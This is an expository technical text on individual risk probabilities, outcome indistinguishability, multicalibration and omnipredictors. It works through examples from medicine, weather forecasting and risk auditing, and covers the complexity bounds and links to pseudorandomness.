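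People interpret such numbers in different ways. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. One woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black, and people in Amsterdam tended to think the number described the amount of rain. According to the survey, meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten.

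### Groups of similar people, or a hidden probability

The meteorologists' answer makes the probability a fact about a group of similar cases, which leads back to the reference class problem. If an insurer uses the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits to estimate his risk of dying within a year, the answer depends on the choice of traits. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, adding that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traces the figure to a genetic testing company's website, which gave "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes, a group that included her.

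Dawid considers whether the death rate among people who match Sam's description would approach a stable value, Sam's "deep" risk, as the description became more detailed. He finds little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the number of matching people shrinks until only Sam is left.

Unlimited data wouldn't help either. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10 percent of his exams, and 40 percent of students fail statistics. Someone who knew only one of these rates could reasonably use it to bet on the result, but the two rates can't both be Karl's risk of failing.

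The alternative is to start with the individual and assume that nature assigns each person a probability, $p^*(x)$, and then draws the outcome at random. But outcomes don't reveal these probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates this with two worlds that no weather record could tell apart. In one, the probability of rain is ½ every day, while in the other, God chose a random set of days before the beginning of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on all others.

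Dawid reviews several more interpretations of probability and finds all of them unsatisfactory to some degree. The one that goes furthest takes a forecaster's individual probabilities as given and checks them against frequencies on every set of days that the forecaster's own information can pick out, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. Over an infinite sequence, any two forecasters who have the same information and pass all these checks must come to agree. But no method can guarantee forecasts that pass. A forecaster could also change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the checks never determine the probability for a particular patient. Dawid thinks it makes no sense to judge forecasts by their distance from objective individual risks, because "there are no such things". He suggests testing forecasts against outcomes and placing limited confidence in those that pass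 a suitable set of tests.

### Outcomes that no test can tell apart

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) makes this suggestion precise. Dwork and colleagues treat a predictor as a simulator. It takes a person $x$ from the population and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $p(x)$, which gives a simulated outcome $\tilde{y}$. A test $A$ receives the person's record with either the real outcome $y$ or the simulated one, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor satisfies OI for a class of tests $\mathcal{A}$, with error $\varepsilon$, if every test in the class outputs 1 about equally often in both cases:

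$$\big|\Pr[A(x, y) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, \tilde{y}) = 1]\big| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the test's advantage. Real and simulated cases involve the same people and differ only in how often the outcome is 1, so the difference inside the absolute value works out as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x) - p(x))\,(A(x,1) - A(x,0))\big].$$

A test can therefore detect the predictor's errors only if its response to the outcome is correlated with them.

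Now suppose that nature leaves nothing to chance. Half of the population is certain to have the outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient algorithm can tell from the records which half a person belongs to. A predictor that outputs ½ for everybody is wrong by ½ about every individual. To see why no efficient test can expose it, turn the test into a way of guessing outcomes. Guess 1 when $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ is 1, guess 0 when it is −1, and toss a coin when it is 0. Substituting $p(x) = ½$ into the formula gives

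$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x) - ½)\,(A(x,1) - A(x,0))\big] = \Pr[\text{the guess is right}] - ½.$$

If no efficient algorithm can guess the outcomes correctly more than 50.1 percent of the time, no efficient test can distinguish them from fair coin tosses with an advantage above 0.001. Coin tosses are therefore as good a model of these outcomes as any for someone with limited computing power.

Each test sees only one case, but limiting the advantage of these tests also limits the advantage of tests that see many. Suppose a test examines 100 cases together, and we replace their real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time. If no test of a single case has an advantage above 0.001, each replacement changes the test's probability of accepting by at most 0.001, so the whole test has an advantage of at most 0.1. Dwork and colleagues prove this for tests that can query the predictor and have access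 to some real cases.

They also considered a stricter standard that compares the probabilities themselves, where a test receives the real outcome together with either $p^*(x)$ or $p(x)$. One simple test makes this standard impossible to meet in practice. It outputs 0 with a probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the number it receives. If every $p^*(x)$ is 0 or 1, passing this test requires an average distance between $p$ and $p^*$ of at most $\varepsilon$, so the predictor would have to learn $p^*$. Comparing outcomes avoids this requirement. It also extends to outcomes that are not yes-or-no, and to tests that compare the losses from different decisions, a version that Gopalan and colleagues call loss OI.

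### What the medical board may see

The strength of the guarantee depends on how much a test can find out about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with real or simulated outcomes, and there are four levels of access to the program:

| Level | What the board can use besides the file and the outcome |
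|---|---|
| No access | Nothing |
| Sample access | The program's prediction for that patient |
| Oracle access | The program's predictions for any patients the board asks about |
| Code access | The program itself |

When tests have no access to the predictions, OI is equivalent to multiaccuracy. In the example of the two equally large clinics, the outcome rates are 0.2 in the north and 0.4 in the south, and the predictor gives everybody 0.3. A test that outputs 1 only for northern patients who have the outcome does so in 10 percent of real cases and 15 percent of simulated ones. Its advantage of 0.05 is the northern clinic's share of the population, ½, multiplied by the error in that clinic's average prediction, 0.1. The same calculation works for any group, so keeping the advantage of each group's test below 0.005 keeps the error below 0.1 in every group with at least 5 percent of the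 population.

Conversely, every test defines two groups: the people for whom it outputs 1 when given the outcome 1, and those for whom it outputs 1 when given the outcome 0. If the average prediction is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the average outcome in both groups, the test's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$. Checking whether a person belongs to one of these groups takes about as much computation as running the test.

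Sample access raises the standard to multicalibration, because a test can pick out the members of a group who receive a particular prediction. In the example of two hospitals with the same blood test, the predictor gives half of the western patients 0.4 and the other half 0.2, although all of them have a risk of 0.3. A test that outputs 1 for western patients with the outcome does so in 15 percent of both real and simulated cases. If the test also requires a prediction of 0.4, it outputs 1 in 7.5 percent of real cases and 10 percent of simulated ones, which reveals the error.

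The two conditions match less closely at this level because some slices of a group are very small. If a predictor uses $m$ values and every group has a share of at least $\gamma$, an advantage of at most $\alpha^2\gamma/m$ guarantees multicalibration with error $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $m = 10$, this bound is 1/20,000. In the other direction, multicalibration with error $\varepsilon/4$ on the groups that the tests define guarantees OI with error $\varepsilon$.

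With oracle access, the board can read the file of a patient who died and ask what the program would have predicted if she had been ten years younger. The extra power comes entirely from choosing such questions after seeing the patient. Suppose the board must ask all its questions in advance, and may bring to the audit only ten yes-or-no notes about the answers. There are 1,024 possible sets of notes, and each defines an ordinary sample-access test. A predictor that passes all 1,024 tests must also pass the one defined by the board's actual notes.

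Code access allows everything that oracle access does, since a board that has the program can run it on any patient. The board can also analyse how the program works.

### The cost of passing stronger tests

The patching algorithm for multicalibration extends to all four levels. It looks for a test $A$ whose advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$, rather than a badly calibrated slice. Let $\Delta$ be the signed advantage, positive if the test outputs 1 more often in real cases. The algorithm adds $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}(A(x,1) - A(x,0))$ to each prediction. If a test queries the predictor, it queries the current version.

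The formula for the advantage implies that each update reduces the average squared distance from $p^*$ by at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$. If every prediction starts at ½, this distance is initially at most ¼, so there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ updates, or 33 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

This limit is the same at every level, but the size of the finished predictor is not. Suppose each test is a circuit with $s$ logical operations. At the two lower levels, every update adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic, so the predictor's size is of order $s/\varepsilon^2$. With oracle access, a test may query the predictor $q$ times, and the circuit needs a full copy of the current predictor for every query. Each update then multiplies the size by about $2q + 1$, which leads to a bound of

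$$s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

With ten queries and 33 updates, the predictor could be more than $10^{43}$ times as large as a test. With code access, the tests can grow with the program they read, and the bound becomes doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. None of these bounds depends on how complicated $p^*$ is.

Dwork and colleagues show that some of this growth is unavoidable if a well-known counting problem is as hard as researchers believe. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another, and counting the cliques of size $k$ among $n$ points seems to take time $n^{ak}$ for some constant $a > 0$. The task is easier for anyone who can already count cliques of size $k-1$. Removing a point from a clique of size $k$ leaves a clique of size $k-1$ among that point's neighbours, so counting the cliques of size $k-1$ among each point's neighbours and adding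 up the results counts each clique of size $k$ exactly $k$ times.

The proof uses an artificial population divided into layers. Each record describes a network, and the outcome depends on the number of cliques of size 3 in the first layer, size 4 in the second, and so on. A fast test could not count the larger cliques by itself, but it can query the predictor about smaller cliques in the layer below and combine the answers. If the predictor is right about one layer, a fast test can therefore check the next. To pass all the tests, the predictor must be able to count the largest cliques, in the top layer, even though every test is fast. The predictor may be wrong about a few records in each layer, so the tests must also correct for occasional errors.

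For $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$, the tests run in time about $n^3$, but no predictor can pass them in time much less than $n^{ak}$. The exponent in this lower bound grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the construction, so the two bounds don't quite match. A second result uses a weaker assumption from complexity theory, but applies only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller and the population is hard to simulate.

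### Whether auditors need oracle access

Dwork and colleagues conclude from these results that if courts use risk predictions, auditors should at least be able to query the algorithm, because auditors with the same computing power can run only weaker tests using past predictions alone. ProPublica had only sample access when it analysed COMPAS, because it worked from scores defendants had already received.

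The theorem shows that a test with sample access can miss errors that a test with oracle access would detect. But the example in its proof depends on outcomes that a test can compute from the outcomes of related records, and the proof gives no reason to think that reoffending or survival has this structure. If a population's outcomes did have it, an auditor with oracle access could reject every predictor that a company had the computing power to run, so a failed audit would not show that the company had been careless.

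The result about asking questions in advance implies that a regulator that can run every possible sample-access test gains nothing by sending a company a list of invented defendants before seeing any outcomes. A real regulator can run only a few of these tests, and the company's answers may help it choose which ones.

Another argument for oracle access needs no complexity theory. An auditor who can query the program can change one entry in a defendant's record and see whether the score changes, or check the scores of people who are missing from the company's files.

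### The link to pseudorandomness

The idea of judging a model by what efficient tests can detect comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator uses a simple deterministic rule to turn a short random key into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. In OI, by contrast, a random model imitates nature, which may be deterministic.

The method of construction is also older than OI. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan showed how to imitate a complicated function by combining a few functions from a simple class until no function in the class could distinguish the imitation from the original. Dwork and colleagues say their algorithm follows this work.

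*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* connects multiaccuracy to a result about leaked secrets. Suppose an attacker learns one bit of information about a secret. If a simple program can produce fake bits that the attacker can't distinguish from the real one, the leak gives the attacker little help. If the secret is a patient's record and the leaked bit is the patient's outcome, the program is a multiaccurate predictor.

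Results from one field can therefore be applied to the other. A known lower bound on the size of such programs implies that a multiaccurate predictor cannot, in general, be simpler than the functions in $C$. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom generators, by contrast, can fool tests much larger than themselves. The same paper also draws a parallel with Endre Szemerédi's theorem that any large, dense network can be divided into parts whose connections look random. If each individual is a pair of points and the outcome is whether they are connected, these divisions correspond to strictly multicalibrated predictors. A weaker theorem by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan corresponds to multiaccuracy.

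### A price that some bettors cannot beat

A prediction can pass every test in a class and still be false, as in the population where ½ is wrong for everybody. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection would detect. But a prediction that passes every test still serves one of the main purposes of a probability.

Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets that pay \$1 if a patient survives, and sets the price at $p(x)$. A bettor follows a rule $b$, which depends on the record and the price. The rule is to buy a ticket when $b = 1$, sell one when $b = -1$, and do nothing when $b = 0$. The bettor's average profit per patient is

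$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(x, p(x))\,(y - p(x))\big].$$

This has the same form as a test's advantage, with $b$ in place of $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$. The corresponding test outputs the outcome when $b = 1$, the opposite of the outcome when $b = -1$, and 0 otherwise. OI with sample access therefore means that no bettor whose test is in the class can make more than $\varepsilon$ per patient on average. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) allows tests that toss coins, which extend this to bets on a fraction of a ticket.

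One interpretation Dawid discusses defines a person's probability for an event as the odds at which that person would bet on it. Suppose a multicalibrated prediction for a patient is 0.3. For anyone who knows only the prediction and one group in $C$ that the patient belongs to, 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays \$1 if the event happens. Someone who knows that the patient belongs to two of the groups may be able to profit at that price unless $C$ also contains the intersection of those groups. In the population where everyone receives a prediction of ½, anyone who could tell the two halves apart would make 50 cents on every ticket.

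The number is therefore a probability relative to a record and a class of tests. Dawid's ideal forecasts likewise depend on the information used to make them, and OI adds a dependence on computing power. A new medical measurement may reveal errors that were previously undetectable. The algorithm can then start from the existing predictor and continue with longer records and new tests, and the number of large corrections remains limited.

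### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Results about weather forecasting seem to undermine even this modest claim. Roth and colleagues recount that in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra gave an algorithm whose forecasts are calibrated in the long run even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses the weather. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result. If a test compares forecasts with outcomes, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass it, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass it too.

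The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which nature chooses the weather, it could pass by announcing them. The minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that passes with high probability against every sequence of weather. The proof does not give a method for finding it.

Dwork and colleagues point out that Sandroni's theorem covers tests that the true probabilities would pass in every possible world, while a test in OI only has to behave differently on real and simulated outcomes in the actual world. For example, a test could simply report whether the patient survived. If 30 percent of patients survive and a predictor gives everybody a 0.9 chance of survival, the test has an advantage of 0.6. It would make no sense as a pass-or-fail test, because even a perfect forecaster would fail it wherever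 most patients die.

This answer is only partly satisfying, because sample-access OI is equivalent to multicalibration, and an ignorant forecaster can pass calibration checks. Online multicalibration algorithms pass them on any sequence of outcomes, so passing is no evidence that a forecaster understands the weather.

But the forecaster in these results is ignorant only at the start, because he sees each day's outcome before making the next forecast and has to use it. Suppose it rains every other day. Predicting ½ every day is calibrated overall, but it fails once $C$ includes the odd-numbered days, and the forecaster must then learn to tell odd days from even ones. A predictor trained on a fixed sample is more constrained, because it must also be right about new cases whose outcomes it never sees. In both settings, a forecaster can pass without knowing the laws of nature, but it must learn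 the patterns that $C$ describes.

### When two predictors disagree

Several multicalibrated predictors can usually fit the same data equally well. One may give a prisoner a low risk of reoffending and another a high risk, and a parole board would have no obvious reason to prefer either. Sandroni's theorem concerns a single forecaster, but later researchers found tests that compare two forecasters and can identify which one knows the true probabilities. If one forecaster says 0.3 and the other says 0.6 on many of the same days, how often it rains on those days will show that at least one of them is wrong.

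Roth and colleagues turn this observation into a procedure for settling disagreements. Suppose two models' predictions differ by more than 0.1 for 20 percent of patients. These patients fall into two sets, according to which model gives the higher prediction, and at least one set contains 10 percent or more of all patients. Within that set, the models' average predictions differ by more than 0.1, so at least one average must be off by more than 0.05, and the set is large enough to find out which.

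For example, let the averages in a set of exactly 10 percent be 0.40 and 0.25, and suppose that 270 of 1,000 patients sampled from it have the outcome. The first model's predictions are too high by 0.13 on average. Subtracting 0.13 from each of them lowers its squared loss by $0.1 \times 0.13^2$, or about 0.0017. The procedure then compares the models again, and stops when they differ by more than 0.1 for less than 20 percent of patients. Let $\alpha$ be this share and $\varepsilon$ the size of difference that counts. If the models' initial squared losses are $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of corrections is at most

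$$\frac{16\,(B_1 + B_2)}{\alpha\varepsilon^2},$$

which is 3,200 if both losses are 0.2.

The amount of data needed is of order $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$, however complicated the models are. Here that is about 12,500 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 500 for estimating the outcome rate in a single group containing 20 percent of cases. The data must not have been used to build either model. Testing models that third parties propose later doesn't require a new sample each time. Every accepted challenge lowers the squared loss, which limits how many can be accepted, so the number of challenges one data set can handle grows exponentially with its size.

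This seems to conflict with the common finding that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. Roth and colleagues explain that researchers usually restrict their models to a fixed class, such as decision trees of limited depth. The corrected model may fall outside that class, so a researcher who requires a shallow tree may be left with several that disagree.

The procedure guarantees that the predictions will agree, but they may still be wrong. Two doctors who both predict ½ for everybody already agree, even if every prediction is wrong. If a third doctor can tell the two halves of the population apart, the third doctor's predictions differ from theirs for everyone, and two corrections are enough to make the first two doctors' predictions perfect. Disagreement can thus reveal a group that nobody had thought to include in $C$. The argument requires both sides to accept the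 same data. If one hospital thinks the other's patients are unlike its own, it has no reason to revise its predictions.

Some people will still receive conflicting predictions. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1 percent of people about whom two models still disagree. The models' agreement about everybody else is little help to him. Roth and colleagues reply that a society can treat such cases differently because there are so few of them, for instance by referring them to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

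This answer is reasonable if the disagreements are spread evenly over the population, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. In a group with share $\mu$, the models' average predictions may differ by up to $\alpha/\mu + \varepsilon$. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and a community makes up 2 percent of the population, half of its members could be in Kasey's position. Running the procedure separately on the community's data would prevent this, if someone thinks to do it and the community is large enough to supply the data.

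## Omnipredictors: one predictor for many loss functions

People often train a predictor without knowing how much harm the decisions based on it could do. A hospital might use one estimate of heart risk to decide who should take a daily aspirin and who should undergo cardiac catheterisation, which is much riskier. Gopalan and colleagues add that doctors may later want to use the same estimate for treatments that don't exist yet.

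We usually choose a loss function and train a model to minimise it, but that model can predict poorly under a different loss. In an example from *Omnipredictors*, a person's outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The best prediction for the squared loss is the mean, $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ (misprinted as 0.45 in the paper). The best prediction for the absolute loss, $|y - t|$, is the median, which is about 0.83. Using the mean instead of the median raises the average absolute loss from 0.38 to 0.43, and using the median instead of the mean raises the average squared loss from 0.20 to 0.28. We also can't work out the median from the mean, because an outcome that is always 0.54 has the same mean but a median of 0.54.

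A predictor that described the whole distribution of outcomes would work for both losses. When the outcome is yes or no, a single probability describes that distribution, so one number per person could in principle work for every loss.

### Turning a probability into an action

Let $\ell(y, t)$ be the loss from taking action $t$ when the outcome is $y$. The action is a number, such as a dose, or 1 for treating a patient and 0 for not treating. If the outcome has probability $p$, the best action is

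$$k_\ell(p) = \arg\min_t\; \big[\,p\,\ell(1,t) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,t)\,\big].$$

This conversion depends only on the loss, so a user can calculate it without any data. The table gives the conversion for four common losses. Its last column, from Sharan's *A multigroup indistinguishability perspective to go beyond loss minimization in ML*, lists the usual method for minimising each loss over linear models.

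| Loss | Formula | $k_\ell(p)$ | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $(y-t)^2$ | $p$ | Linear regression |
| Absolute | $\lvert y-t\rvert$ | 1 if $p \geq ½$, otherwise 0 | Linear programming |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{(1-2y)t})$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Logistic regression |
| Exponential | $e^{(1-2y)t}$ | $½\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | AdaBoost |

Now let $L$ be a family of losses and $C$ a class of rules, each of which maps a record to an action. A predictor $p$ is an $(L, C)$-omnipredictor with error $\delta$ if, for every loss $\ell$ in $L$,

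$$\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))\,] \leq \min_{c \in C}\, \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(y, c(x))\,] + \delta.$$

The best rule $c$ can differ for each loss and use the whole record, whereas the left-hand side uses only the prediction. The original definition allows any conversion of the predictions, but the main theorem uses a slightly modified $k_\ell$. The true probability $p^*$ is an omnipredictor for every family of losses and every class of rules, because $k_\ell(p^*(x))$ is the best possible action for each individual.

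For example, suppose a false alarm, meaning the treatment of somebody who doesn't need it, costs 1 and a missed case costs 4. Treating a person with risk $p$ has an expected cost of $1 - p$, and not treating them has an expected cost of $4p$, so treatment is worthwhile when $p$ is at least 0.2. A calibrated predictor gives 1,000 people these predictions:

| Prediction | People | People with the condition |
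|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 |

The hospital treats the 500 people in the last two rows, with 270 false alarms and 50 missed cases, for a total cost of 470. Later, a riskier treatment replaces the first one and raises the cost of a false alarm to 4. The hospital changes its threshold to ½, which requires no new data or training. It now treats only the 200 people with a prediction of 0.7, at a total cost of 800.

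If the hospital had instead trained a yes-or-no classifier for the original costs, it would know only which 500 people to treat under those costs. Treating the same 500 would now cost 1,280. Its best option using the classifier's output would be to treat nobody, which would cost 1,120.

Ordinary calibration is enough for this comparison, because it makes $k_\ell$ the best rule among those that use the prediction alone. An omnipredictor must also do at least as well as rules that use the rest of the record. The constant prediction of 0.3 for the two clinics is calibrated, but it fails this test if $C$ contains the rule "treat the southern patients".

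### Why multicalibration is enough

Gopalan and colleagues proved in 2021 that any predictor multicalibrated on $C$ is an omnipredictor for $C$ and all convex losses that satisfy a mild limit on steepness. A loss is convex if, for each outcome, the loss from the average of several actions is never more than the average of their losses. All four losses in the table are convex.

The proof is short when multicalibration is exact. Take any rule $c$ in $C$ and consider the people who receive the prediction $v$. Calibration means that a fraction $v$ of them have the outcome. Let $\mu_1$ be the average of $c(x)$ among those who have it and $\mu_0$ the average among those who don't. Convexity allows us to replace the rule's actions with these two averages without increasing the loss:

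$$\mathbb{E}[\,\ell(y, c(x)) \mid p(x)=v\,] \;\geq\; v\,\ell(1,\mu_1) + (1-v)\,\ell(0,\mu_0).$$

No real rule could act this way, since it would need to know each person's outcome, but the expression is still a valid lower bound on the loss. Multicalibration now removes the advantage of knowing the outcome. The covariance between $c(x)$ and $y$ within the level set is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\,c(x), y \mid p(x)=v\,] = v(1-v)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

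and multicalibration makes it zero, so the two averages equal the same number $\mu$. (If $v$ is 0 or 1, there is only one outcome and only one average.) The lower bound becomes $v\,\ell(1,\mu) + (1-v)\,\ell(0,\mu)$, which is the expected loss from taking the action $\mu$ for everybody in the level set. By definition, $k_\ell(v)$ does at least as well as any other single action. Averaging over the level sets completes the proof.

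Among people with the same prediction, variation in $c(x)$ is uncorrelated with the outcome, so it never lowers the average of a convex loss. Suppose everybody in a level set receives the prediction 0.7, and a rule gives half of them 0.4 and the other half 1, regardless of outcome. The rule's average squared loss is 0.30. Giving everybody 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.21.

Real predictors are only approximately multicalibrated, so $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ slightly. This is where the limit on steepness is needed. A loss is $B$-Lipschitz if changing the action by some amount changes the loss by at most $B$ times that amount. Replacing $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ with the overall average $\mu$ then costs at most

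$$B\big(v\,|\mu_1-\mu| + (1-v)\,|\mu_0-\mu|\big) = 2B\,\big|\mathrm{Cov}[\,c(x), y \mid p(x)=v\,]\big|.$$

If the average absolute covariance is at most $\alpha$, the omnipredictor's error is at most $2\alpha B$. For costs of 1 and 4, $B$ is 4, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ the error is at most 0.008 per person. For the 1,000 people in the example, that adds up to at most 8, compared with a total cost of 470.

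The loss only has to satisfy the limit on an interval that contains a nearly optimal action for each outcome, because moving an action from outside the interval to its nearest end can barely increase a convex loss. The squared loss gets steeper as $t$ moves away from the outcome, but on the interval from 0 to 1 it has $B = 2$. The exponential loss has no best action for people with the outcome, because it keeps falling as $t$ grows. Restricting $t$ to the interval from $-\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ gives $B = 1/\varepsilon$ and adds $\varepsilon$ to the error, for a total of $2\alpha/\varepsilon + \varepsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives an error of about 0.09, compared with 0.004 for the squared loss.

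The training algorithm never uses a loss function from $L$. It needs only a weak agnostic learner for $C$, as in the original work on multicalibration. Multicalibration is sufficient for omniprediction, but later work showed that it isn't necessary.

### Thresholds, non-convex losses and constraints

Gopalan and colleagues also give an example that shows how far the theorem can be extended. Each record consists of three random bits, and the outcome is 1 when the number of ones is even. $C$ contains every weighted sum of the bits, plus a constant. Each bit is independent of the outcome, so predicting ½ for everybody is perfectly multicalibrated on $C$. Now consider the rule that outputs 1 when at least two of the bits are 1:

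| Ones in the record | Share of records | Outcome | Rule's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅛ | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅜ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ⅜ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | ⅛ | 0 | 1 |

The rule is wrong for only a quarter of the records, while every conversion of the constant prediction has an average absolute loss of at least ½. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule is a threshold of a function in $C$ and isn't in $C$ itself.

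The same example shows why the loss must be convex. Suppose the loss is $|y - \mathbb{1}(t \geq 0)|$, where $\mathbb{1}(t \geq 0)$ is 1 if the action is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$ belongs to $C$, and its loss is ¼ because only its sign matters. The first step of the proof fails here because it replaces the function's values with their averages among records with the outcome and among those without it. Both averages are exactly 0, so the replacement loses the useful information. Replacing the jump at 0 with a smooth S-shaped curve doesn't fix the problem.

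This limitation matters in practice because a hospital is more likely to compare its predictor with yes-or-no rules such as "treat if the score exceeds 10" than with the score itself. To be sure that its predictor matches these rules, the hospital must include them in $C$. Decision trees with yes-or-no outputs are already rules of this kind.

The theorem also assumes that each decision can be made separately. Suppose the hospital in the cost example can treat only 350 people. It should treat all 200 people with a prediction of 0.7 and half of those with a prediction of 0.3, but to work this out it needs to know how many people receive each prediction. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) studies limits of this kind along with fairness constraints, such as equal treatment rates in two groups. Under such constraints, the conversion may depend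 on a person's group and on the distribution of predictions within each group, even if the predictions are the true probabilities.

Hu and colleagues show that multicalibration on $C$ is not always enough under such constraints. Also requiring multicalibration on every rule in $C$ restricted to each group is enough for equal treatment rates, and for equal treatment rates among people who have the outcome. One predictor then works for all convex losses with limited steepness, and the hospital can choose the constraint after training. More general constraints require multicalibration on the level sets of the rules in $C$, which can be a much larger class.

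### A different line for every set of costs

The main illustration in *Omnipredictors* shows why one simple model can't serve all losses. Each person has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0.1 and 1, and the probability of the outcome is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2}.$$

If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of $\theta$ or more, the people to treat are those on or below the line $x_2 = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,x_1$. The line has a slope of 4 for $\theta = 0.2$, 1 for $\theta = 0.5$ and ¼ for $\theta = 0.8$. The boundary is straight for every threshold, but its direction changes with the costs. Kalai (2007), in *Learning Nested Halfspaces and Uphill Decision Trees*, called functions with this property nested halfspace functions, because the points where such a function is at most a given value always form a halfspace, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

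When false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, the best rule is to treat people whose score $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0. A person with measurements 0.2 and 0.1 and another with measurements 1 and 0.9 both have a score of 0.1, but their risks are 67 and 53 percent. If the risk threshold for treatment rises to 60 percent, only the first should receive treatment, but no function of the score can distinguish them. Standard recalibration methods don't help, because they use only the score.

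Every linear function of the two measurements has this problem, because it is constant along parallel lines, while $p^*$ is constant along lines that fan out from the origin. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that an omnipredictor may have to lie outside $C$, even in natural cases. Multicalibration allows this, since $C$ determines which errors the algorithm checks for but doesn't restrict the predictor's form.

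In this population, multicalibration on just the two functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ is enough to recover $p^*$ exactly. Multiplying out the formula for $p^*$ gives

$$(p^*(x) - v)(x_1 + x_2) = (1-v)\,x_1 - v\,x_2.$$

Multiply both sides by $p^*(x) - v$ and average over the people who receive the prediction $v$. By calibration, the right-hand side becomes a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x)-v)^2(x_1+x_2) \mid p(x)=v\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big[(1-v)x_1 - v x_2,\; y \mid p(x)=v\big] = 0.$$

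Since $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, everyone who receives the prediction $v$ has a true probability of $v$. If the predictor is calibrated and each measurement's average absolute covariance with the outcome is at most $\alpha$, the same calculation shows that the average squared distance from $p^*$ is at most $10\alpha$.

Whether the omnipredictor has to lie outside $C$ depends on the benchmark and the losses. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers benchmark rules that use a linear score directly as the action, with a limit on the size of the weights. The losses are matching losses, which are built from non-decreasing functions that turn scores into probabilities and include the squared and logistic losses. The paper proves that a single linear score, followed by a non-decreasing conversion to a probability, can always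 match the best benchmark rule for every loss in this family. This is consistent with the example of the two measurements, where the benchmark consists of yes-or-no rules with boundaries in different directions. The theorem covers any population in which the measurements have a finite average size, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find the score.

### Competing with linear models

Multicalibration on $C$ extends to linear combinations of functions in $C$, so the 2021 theorem does too. If the absolute values of a combination's weights sum to at most $W$, the omnipredictor's error is at most $2\alpha BW$. Setting $\alpha = 0.0005$ keeps the error to at most 0.01 when $B = 1$ and $W = 10$.

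Each of the four methods in the table of losses minimises one loss over such combinations. An omnipredictor can match all four at once, up to this error. A fitted logistic regression has no comparable guarantee for the other losses when the true probabilities don't follow a logistic model, and Gopalan and colleagues think converting its output is unlikely to provide one.

### Losses within each group

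Minimising average loss over a population can lead to poor predictions for a small group whose best rule differs from everybody else's. Omnipredictors can prevent this. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a collection of groups and $\mathcal{P}$ a class of rules, and let $C$ contain every rule in $\mathcal{P}$ restricted to every group in $\mathcal{T}$, with the value 0 outside the group. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated on $C$ is an omnipredictor within each group when compared with the best rule in $\mathcal{P}$ for that group. For example, a predictor multicalibrated on decision trees with up to five levels of questions can compete with every three-level tree within any group that a two-level tree can identify.

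The loss can also differ between groups. If older patients tolerate a drug less well, a doctor can use the same predictor but set a higher threshold for treating them. *Panprediction* (2025) gave a single definition that requires good predictions on many tasks and for many losses. Ordinary omniprediction is the special case where the only task is the whole population.

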